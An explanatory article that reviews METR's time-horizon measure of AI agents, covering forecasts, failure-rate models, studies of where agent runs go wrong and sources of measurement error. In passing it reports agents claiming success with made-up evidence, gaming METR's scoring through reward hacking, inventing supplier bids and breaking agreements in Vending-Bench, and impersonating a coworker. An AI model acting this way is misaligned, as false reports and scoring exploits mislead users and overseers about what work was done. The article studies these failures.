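In April 2025, o3 had a time horizon of 110 minutes. Reaching a working month of 167 hours would take 6.5 more doublings, or about 3.7 years at the 2025 paper's rate of one doubling every 207 days. That trend leads to a one-month horizon at the end of 2028. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) gives the paper's range for this milestone as 2027 to 2031, allowing for faster and slower growth.

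Progress since then has been closer to the early end of the range. On the paper's trend, o3's successors should have reached about five hours by February 2026, but the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours. The interval for that estimate starts at five hours, so it doesn't rule out the slower trend, but the results for earlier models also suggest faster growth. A METR researcher wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that predictions for software engineering in 2026, made in mid-January, already felt much too conservative a month later.

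Counting again from Claude Opus 4.6, a one-month horizon is 3.8 doublings away. The date depends on which doubling time one believes:

- at 207 days, it comes in April 2028;
- at 131 days, in June 2027;
- at 110 days, in March 2027;
- at 89 days, in January 2027.

The starting point is also uncertain. At 110 days per doubling, a true horizon of five hours in February 2026 would put the forecast date in August 2027, while one of 66 hours would have put it in July 2026. Moving from one end of this single model's interval to the other therefore shifts the forecast by 13 months, nearly as much as switching between the fastest and slowest doubling times.

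These dates are for succeeding half the time on tasks like METR's. If the 80% horizon stays at a fifth of the 50% horizon, it will reach a given length 2.3 doublings after the 50% horizon does, or about eight months later at the current pace. If the gap is as wide as it was for Claude Opus 4.5, the delay will be about a year. Marcus considers reliability the key problem with generative AI, and objects that a chart of 50% horizons doesn't address it.

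### The case for faster growth

The line on METR's chart stays straight only if the doubling time stays the same, but that time could shrink if AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. METR studied this inside Anthropic for 11 weeks and published its findings on 5 November 2026, as reported in the Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. Since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's version of a broad capability index had risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate (interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause, and it attributed most of the acceleration as of October 2026 to AI. It saw no sign of a significant bottleneck ahead.

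Small changes in the doubling time add up quickly. Suppose the next doubling takes 110 days and each one after it takes 10% less time than the one before. The doublings then take 110 days, 99, 89, 80 and so on, and the infinite series adds up to 1,100 days, so the horizon would become infinite in about three years. This is not a forecast, since the constant 10% reduction is an assumption and physical limits would intervene. But it explains how people who look at the same chart can disagree by decades about where the trend leads. The Anthropic result gives some support to a shrinking doubling time, though it comes from one company and uses a different measure. If research at the other leading companies had sped up as much by autumn 2026, one might expect METR's November doubling time to be shorter than its January one, and it wasn't.

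### The case for slower growth

Part of the recent speed may come from developers devoting a larger share of their computing power to reinforcement learning, which they can't do indefinitely. A developer that spends 1% of its computing power on reinforcement learning can increase that amount tenfold, and then tenfold again, without buying more chips. After that, the amount can grow only as fast as the developer's total computing power. On this view, growth has been unusually fast since 2024 because reinforcement learning was catching up, and the horizon will go back to doubling about every seven months, starting from the higher level it has reached. The argument is plausible, but people who made it early in 2026 expected the slowdown to begin that year, and a doubling time of 3.6 months in November gives little sign of it.

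Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues instead that the trend never described real work. He compares extrapolations of METR's chart with data that OpenAI and Google have released about their internal AI use. The horizons in the company data are much shorter than the extrapolated ones, and OpenAI's horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations implied.

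Figures in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* allow a rough test of this. Agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Drawing METR's curve through the middle of each band gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October. That is a doubling every five months, slower than on METR's suite but faster than the old seven-month trend.

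The same curves give an 80% horizon of about 13 minutes in March and 16 minutes in October, which is hardly any growth. These estimates lie well outside the two bands and depend heavily on the assumed shape of the curve, so they are weak evidence by themselves. But they fit Naam's finding and resemble the results for Claude Opus 4.5, whose 50% horizon set a record while its 80% horizon did not grow.

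Naam is right that the level is far lower on this kind of work, since a two-hour horizon in October 2026 only matches o3's horizon on METR's tasks in April 2025. His claim about growth is less well supported, at least at a 50% success rate. If horizons on real research tasks stay about 18 months behind those on METR's suite, the extrapolated dates for a month-long horizon are about 18 months too early, and more than that if the slower doubling persists.

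## Why do AI agents fail more often on longer tasks?

A longer task gives an agent more chances to make a mistake that ruins the result. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, turned this idea into a formula. He assumed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, with the task's length measured by how long a skilled human would need. Statisticians call this chance the hazard rate. Radioactive atoms have a constant hazard rate, which is why physicists can describe them by a half-life.

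### The half-life model

If the hazard rate is constant, an agent's half-life is the same as its 50% time horizon, T50. The agent gets through one half-life with a probability of 1/2, two with 1/4 and three with 1/8. Its chance of completing a task of length t is therefore:

S(t) = 2^(−t/T50)

Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so an agent that can do a day's work can't necessarily do two days' work. If it has a 50% chance of finishing each day's work, it has only a 25% chance of finishing both.

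Solving the formula for t gives the task length at any success rate p:

t = T50 × log₂(1/p)

The 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, since log₂(1/0.8) is 0.32. The 99% horizon is about 1/69 of the 50% horizon, since log₂(1/0.99) is 0.0145. An agent with a 50% horizon of one hour would have an 80% horizon of 19 minutes and a 99% horizon of 52 seconds. If horizons double every 3.6 months, the 99% horizon would reach any given length about 22 months after the 50% horizon did.

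The model predicts much lower success rates than METR's logistic curve for tasks well beyond the horizon. A four-hour task is four half-lives long for this agent, so the model gives it a 1/16 chance of success, or about 6%, compared with 23% from the logistic curve in the earlier worked example.

Ord drew his curve through METR's results for six agents and judged that it fitted about as well as METR's curve, with one adjustable number instead of two. He did not test this formally. METR's 80% horizons were also between a quarter and a sixth of its 50% horizons, which is shorter than his model implies.

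In February 2026, Ord changed his mind. Another researcher had fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which adds a number k to the formula:

S(t) = 2^(−(t/T50)^k)

The hazard rate is constant when k is 1 and appears to fall as the task goes on when k is below 1. Ord reports in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that every model had a k below 1, and most were around 0.6. METR's logistic curve fitted slightly better still. The table shows what each curve predicts for an agent with a one-hour horizon.

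| Task length for a skilled person | Constant hazard | Weibull, k = 0.6 | METR's logistic curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 98% | 91% | 95% |
| 12 minutes | 87% | 77% | 80% |
| 30 minutes | 71% | 63% | 64% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 hours | 25% | 35% | 36% |
| 4 hours | 6% | 20% | 23% |
| 8 hours | 0.4% | 9% | 14% |

The data therefore favour a figure near 20% for the four-hour task, but METR's data aren't enough to tell whether the Weibull or the logistic curve is right at very high success rates. In the fits Ord discusses, the Weibull curve's 99% horizon is only a twentieth of the logistic curve's.

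### Does the risk fall as a task goes on?

A falling hazard rate would be good news, because it might mean that an agent that gets through the early part of a task has understood it, or that agents can repair their mistakes, so fewer mistakes make them fail. The hazard rate for people seemed to fall even more steeply, with a k of about 0.37 on the same tasks.

But a slow decline in success can also come from mixing easy and hard tasks. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025. Suppose an agent has a half-life of four hours on half its tasks and 15 minutes on the other half. On one-hour tasks, it completes 84% of the easy ones and 6% of the hard ones, or 45% overall. On four-hour tasks, it completes 50% of the easy ones and almost none of the hard ones, or 25% overall. If every task had the same constant hazard, a success rate of 45% at one hour would fall to 4% at four hours. The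 decline is slower here because nearly all the long tasks the agent completes are easy ones, even though its risk of failure never falls during a task and it never recovers from a mistake.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that this problem affects any time-horizon curve of METR's type. If the slope β is 1 or less, as it was for most models in the 2025 paper, the curve could come either from tasks that each have a constant hazard rate or from tasks on which the hazard rate rises as the agent goes on. More data of the same kind would not distinguish between these explanations, because each task appears at only one length.

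Repeated runs of the same task provide some information about whether the risk of failure changes during a task. If the risk is constant, an agent is as likely to complete a one-hour task twice as to complete a two-hour task of the same kind once, since either way it has to work for two hours without failing. If the risk falls during a task, the second hour of the two-hour task is safer than the first, so the agent is more likely to complete that task once than the one-hour task twice.

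Zhao applied this test to METR's runs and found no clear evidence of a falling risk for any model. In the TH1 data, five leading models were more likely to succeed twice at one length than once at double the length, which suggests a rising risk. In TH1.1, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times.

The test assumes that runs of a task are independent and that a long task behaves like a short one that continues for longer. METR's data can't confirm either assumption. A simpler explanation for the result is that human time may be a loose measure of difficulty. If an agent can do some two-hour tasks but lacks the skill for others, its runs on each task will tend to have the same outcome, whatever happens during the run. METR's results for GPT-5 on tasks near its horizon looked much like this.

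The half-life model is still useful for tasks close to an agent's horizon. Its predictions are poor for tasks much shorter or longer than that, but this is not evidence that agents have learned to recover from errors. Researchers would need to test agents on the same task at several lengths to find out whether they have.

### How small errors add up

The same reasoning works with steps in place of minutes. If an agent gets each step right with probability p, and any mistake ruins the task, it completes n steps with probability p^n. It has an even chance of success when:

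n = ln 0.5 ÷ ln p

If errors are independent and any error fails the task, an agent with 90% accuracy per step has about a 50% chance of completing a seven-step task. At 99% accuracy, it has the same chance on a task of 69 steps, and at 99.9%, on one of 693. Improving accuracy from 99% to 99.5% halves the error rate and so doubles the number of steps to 138, though the improvement looks negligible on a test of single steps.

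*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) used this calculation to explain how time horizons could keep doubling while scores on short tests barely moved. Each doubling requires the error rate to halve, from 1% to 0.5% and then to 0.25%, so each gain in accuracy is smaller than the last. The calculation leaves out recovery from mistakes, which can matter as much as accuracy. An agent that makes mistakes on 1% of steps but fixes nine in ten of those mistakes will last about as long as one that makes mistakes on 0.1% of steps and fixes none.

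Sinha and colleagues then tested whether accuracy stays the same over a long task. They gave models a dictionary in which common five-letter words stood for whole numbers between −99 and 99. Each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning or factual knowledge, so a failure could only come from carrying out the steps.

The researchers first tested models from two families, Qwen3 and Gemma3, without letting them reason before answering. All but the smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. Even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% per turn would take 69 turns to reach that failure rate. Larger models lasted longer, although the smaller ones could already do a single step. Accuracy on each turn also fell as the runs went on.

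The models' accuracy may have fallen over time because the text kept growing or because they could see their own earlier mistakes. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' past answers with invented ones containing a chosen share of errors, and measured accuracy at turn 100. When the past answers were all correct, models with more than 200 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) were still nearly perfect. When the researchers added errors, accuracy dropped, even for the largest models. They call this effect self-conditioning, and suggest that it occurs because models are trained to predict the most likely continuation of a text, and a list full of mistakes makes another mistake more likely.

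Prompting models to reason in writing before each answer did not remove the effect. The effect disappeared in versions of Qwen3 that their developer had trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering. These versions were as accurate at turn 100 after a history of wrong answers as after a history of correct ones. Deleting older turns also helped, but it is safe only when the model needs nothing from them. Asking models to check their own totals had mixed results, because the checking used up the text they had available and introduced new mistakes.

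Either kind of reasoning increased how much a model could do in a single turn. Without it, even very large models could not reliably add more than six numbers. With it, GPT-5 completed 2,176 steps at 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet, 384 for Grok 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If errors were equally likely at every step, GPT-5 made one about every 9,800 steps and Claude 4 Sonnet one about every 1,900, so both would score above 99.9% on a test of single steps. These figures are for models from 2025 and are weak evidence about the limits of later ones.

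Agents on more realistic tasks sometimes show a similar pattern. Sinha and colleagues reviewed failures that other researchers had annotated and judged that between 20% and 48% of them, depending on the benchmark, resembled self-conditioning. But a correct step is harder to define in those tasks, and agents can often undo a mistake, which the running-total test does not allow.

### Where failed runs go wrong

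In 2025, Kwa and colleagues read failed runs by two OpenAI models, a November 2023 version of GPT-4 and the later reasoning model o1, and sorted the failures by type.

| Type of failure | GPT-4 | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating actions that had failed | 12 | 2 |
| Giving up too early | 8 | 16 |
| Mistakes in mental arithmetic or reasoning | 6 | 7 |
| Poor planning or choice of tools | 4 | 6 |
| Other | 1 | 1 |
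| Total | 31 | 32 |

The drop from 12 failures to two in the first row suggests that o1 adapted to mistakes much better. The other rows are harder to compare because o1 succeeded at more tasks, so its failures came from harder ones. The samples are also small.

A later study, *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), recorded when mistakes happened in 1,794 runs in which agents worked through a command line, using seven models and three scaffolds. An AI model drafted labels for the runs, people made the final decisions, and two people reviewed every failed run. The failed runs had a median length of 27 steps, but the error that decided the outcome came at a median of step 7. Visible signs of trouble appeared around step 16.

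In one run, an agent tried to move into a project's folder at step 2. The command failed without an error message, so the agent assumed it was in the right place and built a website in the wrong folder. It discovered the mistake at step 23, when it tried to save the work to the project.

Acting on an unchecked assumption was the most common cause, at 31% of failures. In total, 58% came from ignoring, forgetting or misreading information the agent already had, compared with 33% from a lack of knowledge or skill. Agents often carried on long after the decisive error, and these extra steps make the error look earlier in the run than it would in a successful attempt. The early errors therefore don't show that the start of a task is the riskiest part.

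In 71% of successful runs, the agent made at least one error and recovered, usually within about five steps. Successful and failed runs contained visible signs of error about equally often, but the agent responded to at least one sign in time in 92% of the successful runs and only 37% of the failed ones. Some of this difference is expected, because a run is more likely to succeed if the agent recovers from its errors. Even so, these results are hard to reconcile with a model in which any error is fatal. In 26% of the failed runs, the agent claimed success with made-up evidence, typically starting when the run could no longer recover.

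Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, found a similar pattern in 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. In the larger of the two collections they used, the original fault came at a median of 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of all the failures, the record contained evidence against the mistake before the run ended, but the agents acted on it in only seven runs. The agents noticed a problem more often than that, and usually tried again or changed the plan. No response fully removed the mistaken belief or faulty plan, so the same problem tended to return in another form. An AI model labelled the runs, and no person has systematically checked its labels. But in the runs that also had earlier human labels to compare, the model placed the start of the fault within one step of the human label 59% of the time.

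Wang and colleagues also judged which safeguards could have caught each fault:

- An independent reviewer that reads the evidence the agent ignored could have caught 74%.
- Fixing the task's requirements and limits at the start could have caught 67%.
- Checking beliefs against the actual files or web pages before acting on them could have caught 43%.
- Rules for stopping a run that makes no progress could have caught 40%.

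Restoring an earlier saved state would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. In most of the others, the fault was in the plan or the instructions, so the agent would have repeated it.

These judgements were made after the event, and nobody reran the agents with the safeguards in place. A test by Zhao and colleagues is a reason for caution about the 74%. They cut off 600 finished runs at various points, then used a separate AI model to classify whether each run was already beyond recovery, based only on the part before the cut. The model detected 18% of the cases that were beyond recovery when given only the task's name, and 29% when also given the requirements. Most of its warnings were correct, but few would have come early enough to save the run.

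Some failures have causes outside the agent. Wang and colleagues searched one set of 58 runs and found that a content filter had stopped the agent in charge in 26 of them. In 25 of those 26, the surrounding software then submitted a final answer that no agent had written.

### Different kinds of long task

Researchers call all of these tasks "long-horizon", but a task can be long in several ways:

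- Human task time is what METR's time horizon measures.
- The number of steps is how many actions the agent takes.
- The number of tokens, or pieces of text, is how much the model reads and writes.
- Elapsed time is how long the run takes by the clock.
- Dependence is how much later steps rely on earlier ones being right.

An agent can take far more steps than a task requires, so counting its steps can make a simple task look demanding. Wang and colleagues describe a run in which an agent had to ask a coworker called Alex Turner where to find a project's files. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and then spent 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. The run was long because the agent had failed, and a competent agent would have needed far fewer steps.

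*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tests agents on a long series of easy steps rather than one hard task. It gave agents $500 and a simulated vending machine that cost $2 a day to run. The agents had to order stock by email, fill the machine, set prices and collect the cash. A run lasted up to 2,000 messages, and most runs used about 25 million tokens and took five to ten hours.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished five runs with an average of $2,218 in cash and stock, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the simulation. Yet its worst run ended with $476, and in at least one run it sold nothing. Every model failed in some runs. In one, Claude 3.5 Sonnet treated an order as delivered before it arrived, failed to stock the machine and decided to close the business. When the daily fee continued, it tried to contact the FBI. These failures had no clear link to when the model's context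 window filled up.

In one hard task from METR's suite, an agent has to repair a language model whose embeddings are in the wrong order. It first has to work out a method, and it can fail for lack of an idea however consistent it is. Running a vending machine takes few ideas, and an agent can survive many small mistakes, since a late order loses only a few days' sales. But the agent has to keep an accurate picture of the business for months and correct that picture when something doesn't fit. The half-life model suits this kind of work badly because one mistake doesn't end the task and the result is a sum of money rather than a pass or fail.

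Later models have done much better at it. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a harder version that lasts a simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who want refunds. Its makers estimate that a person with a strong strategy could earn about $63,000. In a version where models competed, Claude Opus 5 set a record in 2026 with an average final balance of $11,182, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. Because of the competition, this result can't be reliably compared directly with the human estimate. The model also invented supplier bids, broke agreements with its rivals and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds, so some of its profit may have come from dishonesty rather than good management.

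## How accurate are time-horizon estimates?

METR's estimate for a single model can easily be wrong by a factor of two, but its estimate of how fast horizons grow is more reliable. METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours and 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour and 49 minutes to 20 hours and 25 minutes. Thomas Kwa, a main author of the 2025 paper, wrote in his January note for METR that he had no idea whether the true value was 3.5 or 6.5 hours.

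That interval accounts for chance variation in which tasks are in the suite and how the runs went, but not for errors in the human times or in the assumed shape of the curve. The table lists the sources of error whose size is roughly known. Most figures come from METR's March 2026 post on its modelling assumptions, and the two on failed attempts and shared errors come from ErnestScribbler.

| Source of error | Effect on the 50% horizon |
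|---|---|
| Which tasks are in the suite | Often a factor of 2 either way |
| Leaving out people's failed attempts | Horizons 28% to 47% longer if counted |
| An error in human times that affects every task alike | A factor of 2.3 either way |
| Random errors in task lengths | Best models perhaps 30% lower if corrected (0% to 60%) |
| The penalty METR removed in March 2026 | Recent models up to 20% lower once corrected |
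| The shape of the curve | Recent models up to 35% lower with other reasonable curves |
| Including public tasks | Usually 5% to 10%; 40% for Claude Opus 4.6 |
| The software that runs the agent | Up to about 35% either way |
| How METR treats runs that exploit the scoring | A factor of 24 for GPT-5.6 Sol |

These effects can't simply be added together, because they come from different models and some of them overlap.

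### Too few long tasks

In 2025, the best models mostly had horizons between one and four hours. shash42's *How to game the METR plot* (2025) points out that only 14 tasks in TH1 fall in that range, and argues that this is far too few to support conclusions about when AGI will arrive or how good individual models are.

TH1.1 added longer tasks, but the models soon caught up. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have changed Claude Opus 4.6's estimated horizon from about 14.5 hours to about eight or 20.

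Timing people on longer tasks is expensive. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so one attempt at a 160-hour task would cost $8,000 or more. If half the attempts failed, as almost half did on HCAST and RE-Bench, METR would spend about $16,000 for each successful completion. Lee also doubts that many experienced programmers would take several weeks away from their jobs to attempt such a task.

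Kwa largely accepts this criticism. He wrote that METR had done the minimum work needed to establish a robust trend, because making tasks and timing people were both very expensive, and that the small suite was fine at first but was becoming a problem. He also said that comparisons between models are a little more precise than the individual time-horizon estimates, since models tend to do well or badly on the same tasks.

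### The people METR timed

Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, considers the human completion times the worst part of the method. METR found its HCAST baseliners, the people whose times it measured, mainly through its employees' professional networks. It had only about three successful attempts per task, many by the same people. Witkin objects that nobody can generalise from such a small group to all software engineers, let alone to "humans".

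He also criticises how baseliners were paid. They earned $50 to $100 an hour plus bonuses, and the only bonus for speed went to the fastest person on each task, so someone with little chance of being fastest could earn more by working slowly. Kwa and colleagues worried instead that people guessed quickly or gave up early to move on to better-paid tasks. It isn't clear which effect was larger.

Witkin's evidence on expertise is stronger. METR had both baseliners and the engineers who maintained its code solve problems in that code, and the engineers were 5 to 18 times faster. A five-hour horizon might therefore represent an hour or less of a specialist's work. Kwa agreed that top engineers would be faster than the baseliners, and said that making the same choices throughout mattered most. A new hire's time is a reasonable unit if readers know that METR uses it, but Witkin is right that METR's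 short public summaries didn't make this clear.

If every task length were overestimated by the same factor, the doubling time would stay the same. Witkin doubts that the error is uniform, because specialist knowledge probably saves more time on long tasks than on short ones. The horizon doubled 11.7 times between GPT-2, at two seconds, and o3, at 110 minutes. By a rough calculation, it would have doubled 8.4 times if specialists needed the full estimated time for the shortest tasks but only a tenth of it for the longest. The doubling time would then be about 290 days instead of 207, which is 40% longer but still means very fast growth.

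Witkin also objected that METR's intervals leave out the uncertainty about the human times, which he expected to be enormous. ErnestScribbler later added this uncertainty and found that the intervals widened by only 14%. Random errors on different tasks largely cancel out, but an error shared by all tasks would remain. ErnestScribbler could not test whether stronger baseliners had taken the harder tasks. If they had, hard tasks would look too short, which could change the doubling time.

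### Errors in task lengths

For 29% of the tasks in TH1.1, the length is an expert's estimate. When METR checked such estimates on tasks that people later completed, about 80% were within a factor of four of the true length. The times from single human attempts were only slightly more accurate, with about 80% within a factor of three.

Random errors in estimating task length tend to make the longest tasks look longer than they are. Suppose ten tasks each take ten hours, but the estimates for them range from four hours to 25. A model that completes the task labeled 25 hours gets too much credit, because the task takes only ten. METR therefore expects these errors to raise the estimated time horizons of the best models.

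METR measured this effect in two ways. It first capped every task length at eight hours. This lowered recent models' horizons by only 10% to 15%, so a few badly overestimated tasks were not the main reason for the high results. METR then added random errors to the task lengths, measured how the horizons changed, and extended the pattern backwards to estimate the horizons with no errors. This gave the 30% in the table, with its very wide range.

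Leaving out failed human attempts has the opposite effect. If both corrections apply in full to the best models, a 30% reduction combined with an increase of 28% to 47% would leave their horizons between 10% lower and 3% higher. The two errors may therefore roughly cancel, although this calculation assumes they are independent.

### The March 2026 correction

Until March 2026, METR's software mistakenly penalized steep slopes, which flattened every curve. Most tasks in the suite are much shorter than a strong model's horizon. The curve has to match the model's high success rates on those tasks, and a flatter curve then falls to 50% at a longer task length. The mistake therefore made strong models' horizons too long. It tended to make weak models' horizons too short, so progress looked slightly faster than it was. Becker's figure of 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 appears to be from before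 the correction. METR's corrected value is 11 hours and 59 minutes, or 17% less.

The shape of the fitted curve can also distort the estimates. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes failed very easy tasks. METR's formula treats such failures as almost impossible, so they flatten the curve. When METR changed the data so that the model passed every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the altered results were better than the real ones. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours.

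METR also tried 11 other ways of fitting the data. The resulting 50% horizons for Claude Opus 4.6 varied by a factor of about 1.5, and the 80% horizons by a factor of two. Most reasonable alternatives lowered recent models' 50% horizons but generally kept them within the published intervals. The method that best predicted results on tasks left out of the fitting gave every model the same slope.

### Why tenfold increases aren't all equal

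Drew Nguyen and William Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, started from this version with a shared slope when they reanalysed METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in October 2026. Their first model has the form:

log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = α − β f(log t)

- p is the system's chance of completing a task.
- α is the system's ability.
- β is the slope, which is the same for every system.
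- t is the human time.
- f converts the logarithm of human time into difficulty for AI.

In METR's method, f is a straight line. Nguyen and Fithian used a spline, a smooth curve made of several joined pieces, and required only that difficulty never fall as tasks get longer. METR had also tried splines, but fitted a separate one for each AI system. Nguyen and Fithian fitted one curve to all 26 systems, so they had much more data for each part of it.

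The second model uses item response theory to estimate each task's difficulty from the AI results as well as from its length. Two half-hour tasks can therefore differ in difficulty, and tasks from the same family can be easy or hard together. The model also allows outcomes to be correlated across repeated runs of a task. If the runs were independent, about 60% of the sets of repeated runs would have been all passes or all failures, but 83% were. Researchers therefore learn much less from repeating a task than from trying a new one.

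To test the two models, the researchers fitted them to four-fifths of the task families, predicted the results for the remaining fifth, and repeated this until they had predicted every family. Both models beat the straight-line version on all 12 measures of accuracy. For most individual AI systems, though, the second model's improvement was too small to be certain.

Because of the nearly flat stretch between two and 30 minutes, equal proportional increases in the horizon can require very different improvements in an agent's success rate. With a straight line and the slope of 0.86 from the earlier worked example, an agent completes about 12% of tasks ten times as long as its horizon. But if going from three minutes to 30 adds only a tenth as much difficulty as usual, an agent with a three-minute horizon would complete 45% of 30-minute tasks. It would need to gain only five percentage points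 on those tasks to reach a 30-minute horizon. To then reach a five-hour horizon, it would have to raise its success rate on five-hour tasks from 12% to 50%.

Horizons in the flat stretch are also imprecise, because a small change in an agent's results changes them a lot. The new methods substantially changed the estimates for six systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, moving some outside METR's 95% intervals. This sensitivity may help explain why the estimated horizon for the November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell by more than half when METR switched to TH1.1.

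After rescaling, the ability scores (α) from the second model were almost identical to METR's published horizons, so METR's chart may be a better record of AI ability on these tasks than of how long the tasks are. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth, but they warn that the relationship between human time and difficulty could become unusually flat or steep beyond 30 hours, where they had no data. Kinniment and colleagues extended the tasks with TH2 a month later.

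### When agents exploit the scoring

Reward hacking can change a horizon more than any of these statistical choices, because it produces runs that are hard to classify. For GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that METR assessed in June 2026, the estimated horizon was 11.3 hours when such runs were counted as failures, 71 hours when they were left out, and more than 270 hours when they were counted as passes.

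The highest value is about 24 times the lowest, a difference of 4.6 doublings, or nearly 17 months of progress at 110 days per doubling. The two higher values far exceed the longest tasks in TH1.1, so they depend on extending the curve past the data. METR did not consider the figures robust.

None of the three ways of counting runs in which an agent exploits the scoring gives its true horizon. Counting them as failures can underestimate the agent's ability, because it might have been able to do the tasks properly. Leaving them out can overestimate its ability if it exploits the scoring mainly on tasks it finds hard. Counting them as passes gives the agent credit for work it didn't do. For a user who wants the work done as asked, the most relevant estimate is the lowest one, which counts these runs as failures.

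### Scaffolds, budgets and familiar tasks

When METR moved from Vivaria to Inspect, it compared five models on the TH1 tasks using both systems, each with its own scaffold. METR reported in January that GPT-4o's horizon fell from 9.2 minutes with Vivaria to 6.0 with Inspect, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164. Some of this was random variation between runs. Only GPT-4o and o3 had statistically clear differences in their scores, and both scored higher with Vivaria.

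Time horizons also leave out cost. METR limits the time and text that an agent can use, so a model may fail a task that it could have completed with a larger budget. A successful run may also cost more than paying a person. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the "expenditure horizon", which METR proposed in 2026 to compare spending on people and AI agents. It is the budget at which a person and an AI agent achieve the same improvement.

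METR tried this measure on a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. It estimated that people spent about $2,500 for each 1% increase in speed, though it considered this figure very uncertain. Six AI models could each spend up to $10,000 per run. Their expenditure horizons, the amounts above which people got more for the money, ranged from zero to $3,300. This is only one task, but it shows that an agent doesn't necessarily keep up with people when both have the same large budget.

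A model may also have seen a task or its solution during training. Witkin identified 35 of the 46 HCAST task families in TH1. Of these, 11 had public solutions, and another ten had public tasks but no public solutions. He argues that memorised answers may therefore have raised some scores.

METR tested its time-horizon estimates by removing the 34 tasks in TH1.1 that it counts as public. Most 50% horizons barely changed, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 11 hours and 59 minutes to 7 hours and 11 minutes. The drop came almost entirely from the five RE-Bench research problems. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded every time on one that Claude Opus 4.5 had always failed.

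Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks. METR thought the scores were legitimate because Claude Opus 4.6 is generally strong at this sort of optimisation. It suspected that the drop mainly showed how much a few tasks can matter. The test is reassuring for most models, but METR counts fewer tasks as public than Witkin's analysis suggests, so some familiar tasks may have remained. Developers can also train on very similar tasks without using METR's own. Kwa pointed out that any task a computer can score can become training material, which makes it hard to design a test that doesn't overestimate performance on real work.

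### Does capability have a natural scale?

Gregory Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that even better data wouldn't show how much more capable one model is than another. That would require an interval scale, on which equal steps always represent equal amounts, just as a rise of one degree Celsius is always the same amount of warming. Lewis thinks AI capability has no such scale, though researchers can often tell which of two models is better.

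Lewis notes that a model's time horizon grows by a roughly constant factor for each extra point on METR's task suite, so the same results can look like steady progress in points or explosive growth in hours. If capability increased in proportion to hours, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 (5 hours and 20 minutes) to Claude Opus 4.6 (12 hours) would be larger than all earlier progress combined. If each doubling counted equally, that step would be much smaller than the earlier progress, at 1.2 doublings compared with more than 13 between GPT-2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

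The speed-up since 2024 appears in both METR's horizons and Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. He also doubts that this agreement makes the speed-up more credible. Researchers tend to choose tests that can distinguish between current models, so changes in the tests may have affected both measures.

In January, Kwa had made the more modest claim that the time horizon converts benchmark results into an intuitive comparison with humans. Lewis's objection doesn't contradict this, because hours of human work are a meaningful unit even if they don't measure capability itself. The horizon can double without the model being twice as capable.

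*Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* raises the opposite concern, that METR's figures understate progress towards human-level performance. People also fail more often on longer tasks, so a fixed 50% success rate becomes harder to meet relative to human performance as tasks get longer. The post compares AI with people's success rates at each task length, and estimates that AI would reach human level on METR's software tasks in early 2026, or late 2026 with a stronger human baseline. But this comparison depends heavily on how often METR's baseliners failed, and some may have given up because of how METR paid them.

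### Which conclusions survive

Witkin, who concludes that the METR graph "cannot be saved", is right that it doesn't give reliable task lengths for people in general. But the known errors are too small to explain the growth it shows. The horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2 to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, a factor of about 21,600. Even if the latest value were ten times too high, the increase would be more than 2,000-fold.

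Kwa stands by the long-run doubling time of six to seven months and the extrapolation to month-long tasks by about 2030. He considers these the paper's most important results and thinks the exact horizon of any one model matters much less. The evidence supports the growth rate for software and research tasks, though it is less certain that this rate applies to other kinds of work. METR found similar trends on other benchmarks, but Witkin replied in a comment at Transformer that many of these also relied on guessed human times and that AI companies trained heavily for all of them.

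The claim that growth sped up after 2024 is plausible but less secure. The period since then covers fewer doublings, so the same error changes the result more, and the claim relies on long tasks, most of which METR has not timed.

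## Do time horizons predict performance on real work?

Agents usually do worse on real work than their time horizons suggest, because METR's tasks leave out much of what makes a job difficult. METR listed several of these omissions in the 2025 paper, in a passage Witkin quotes. A computer has to be able to score every task, so few tasks are open-ended or call for a value judgement. Most don't require the agent to conserve a limited resource, and mistakes have serious consequences in very few.

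### Messy tasks

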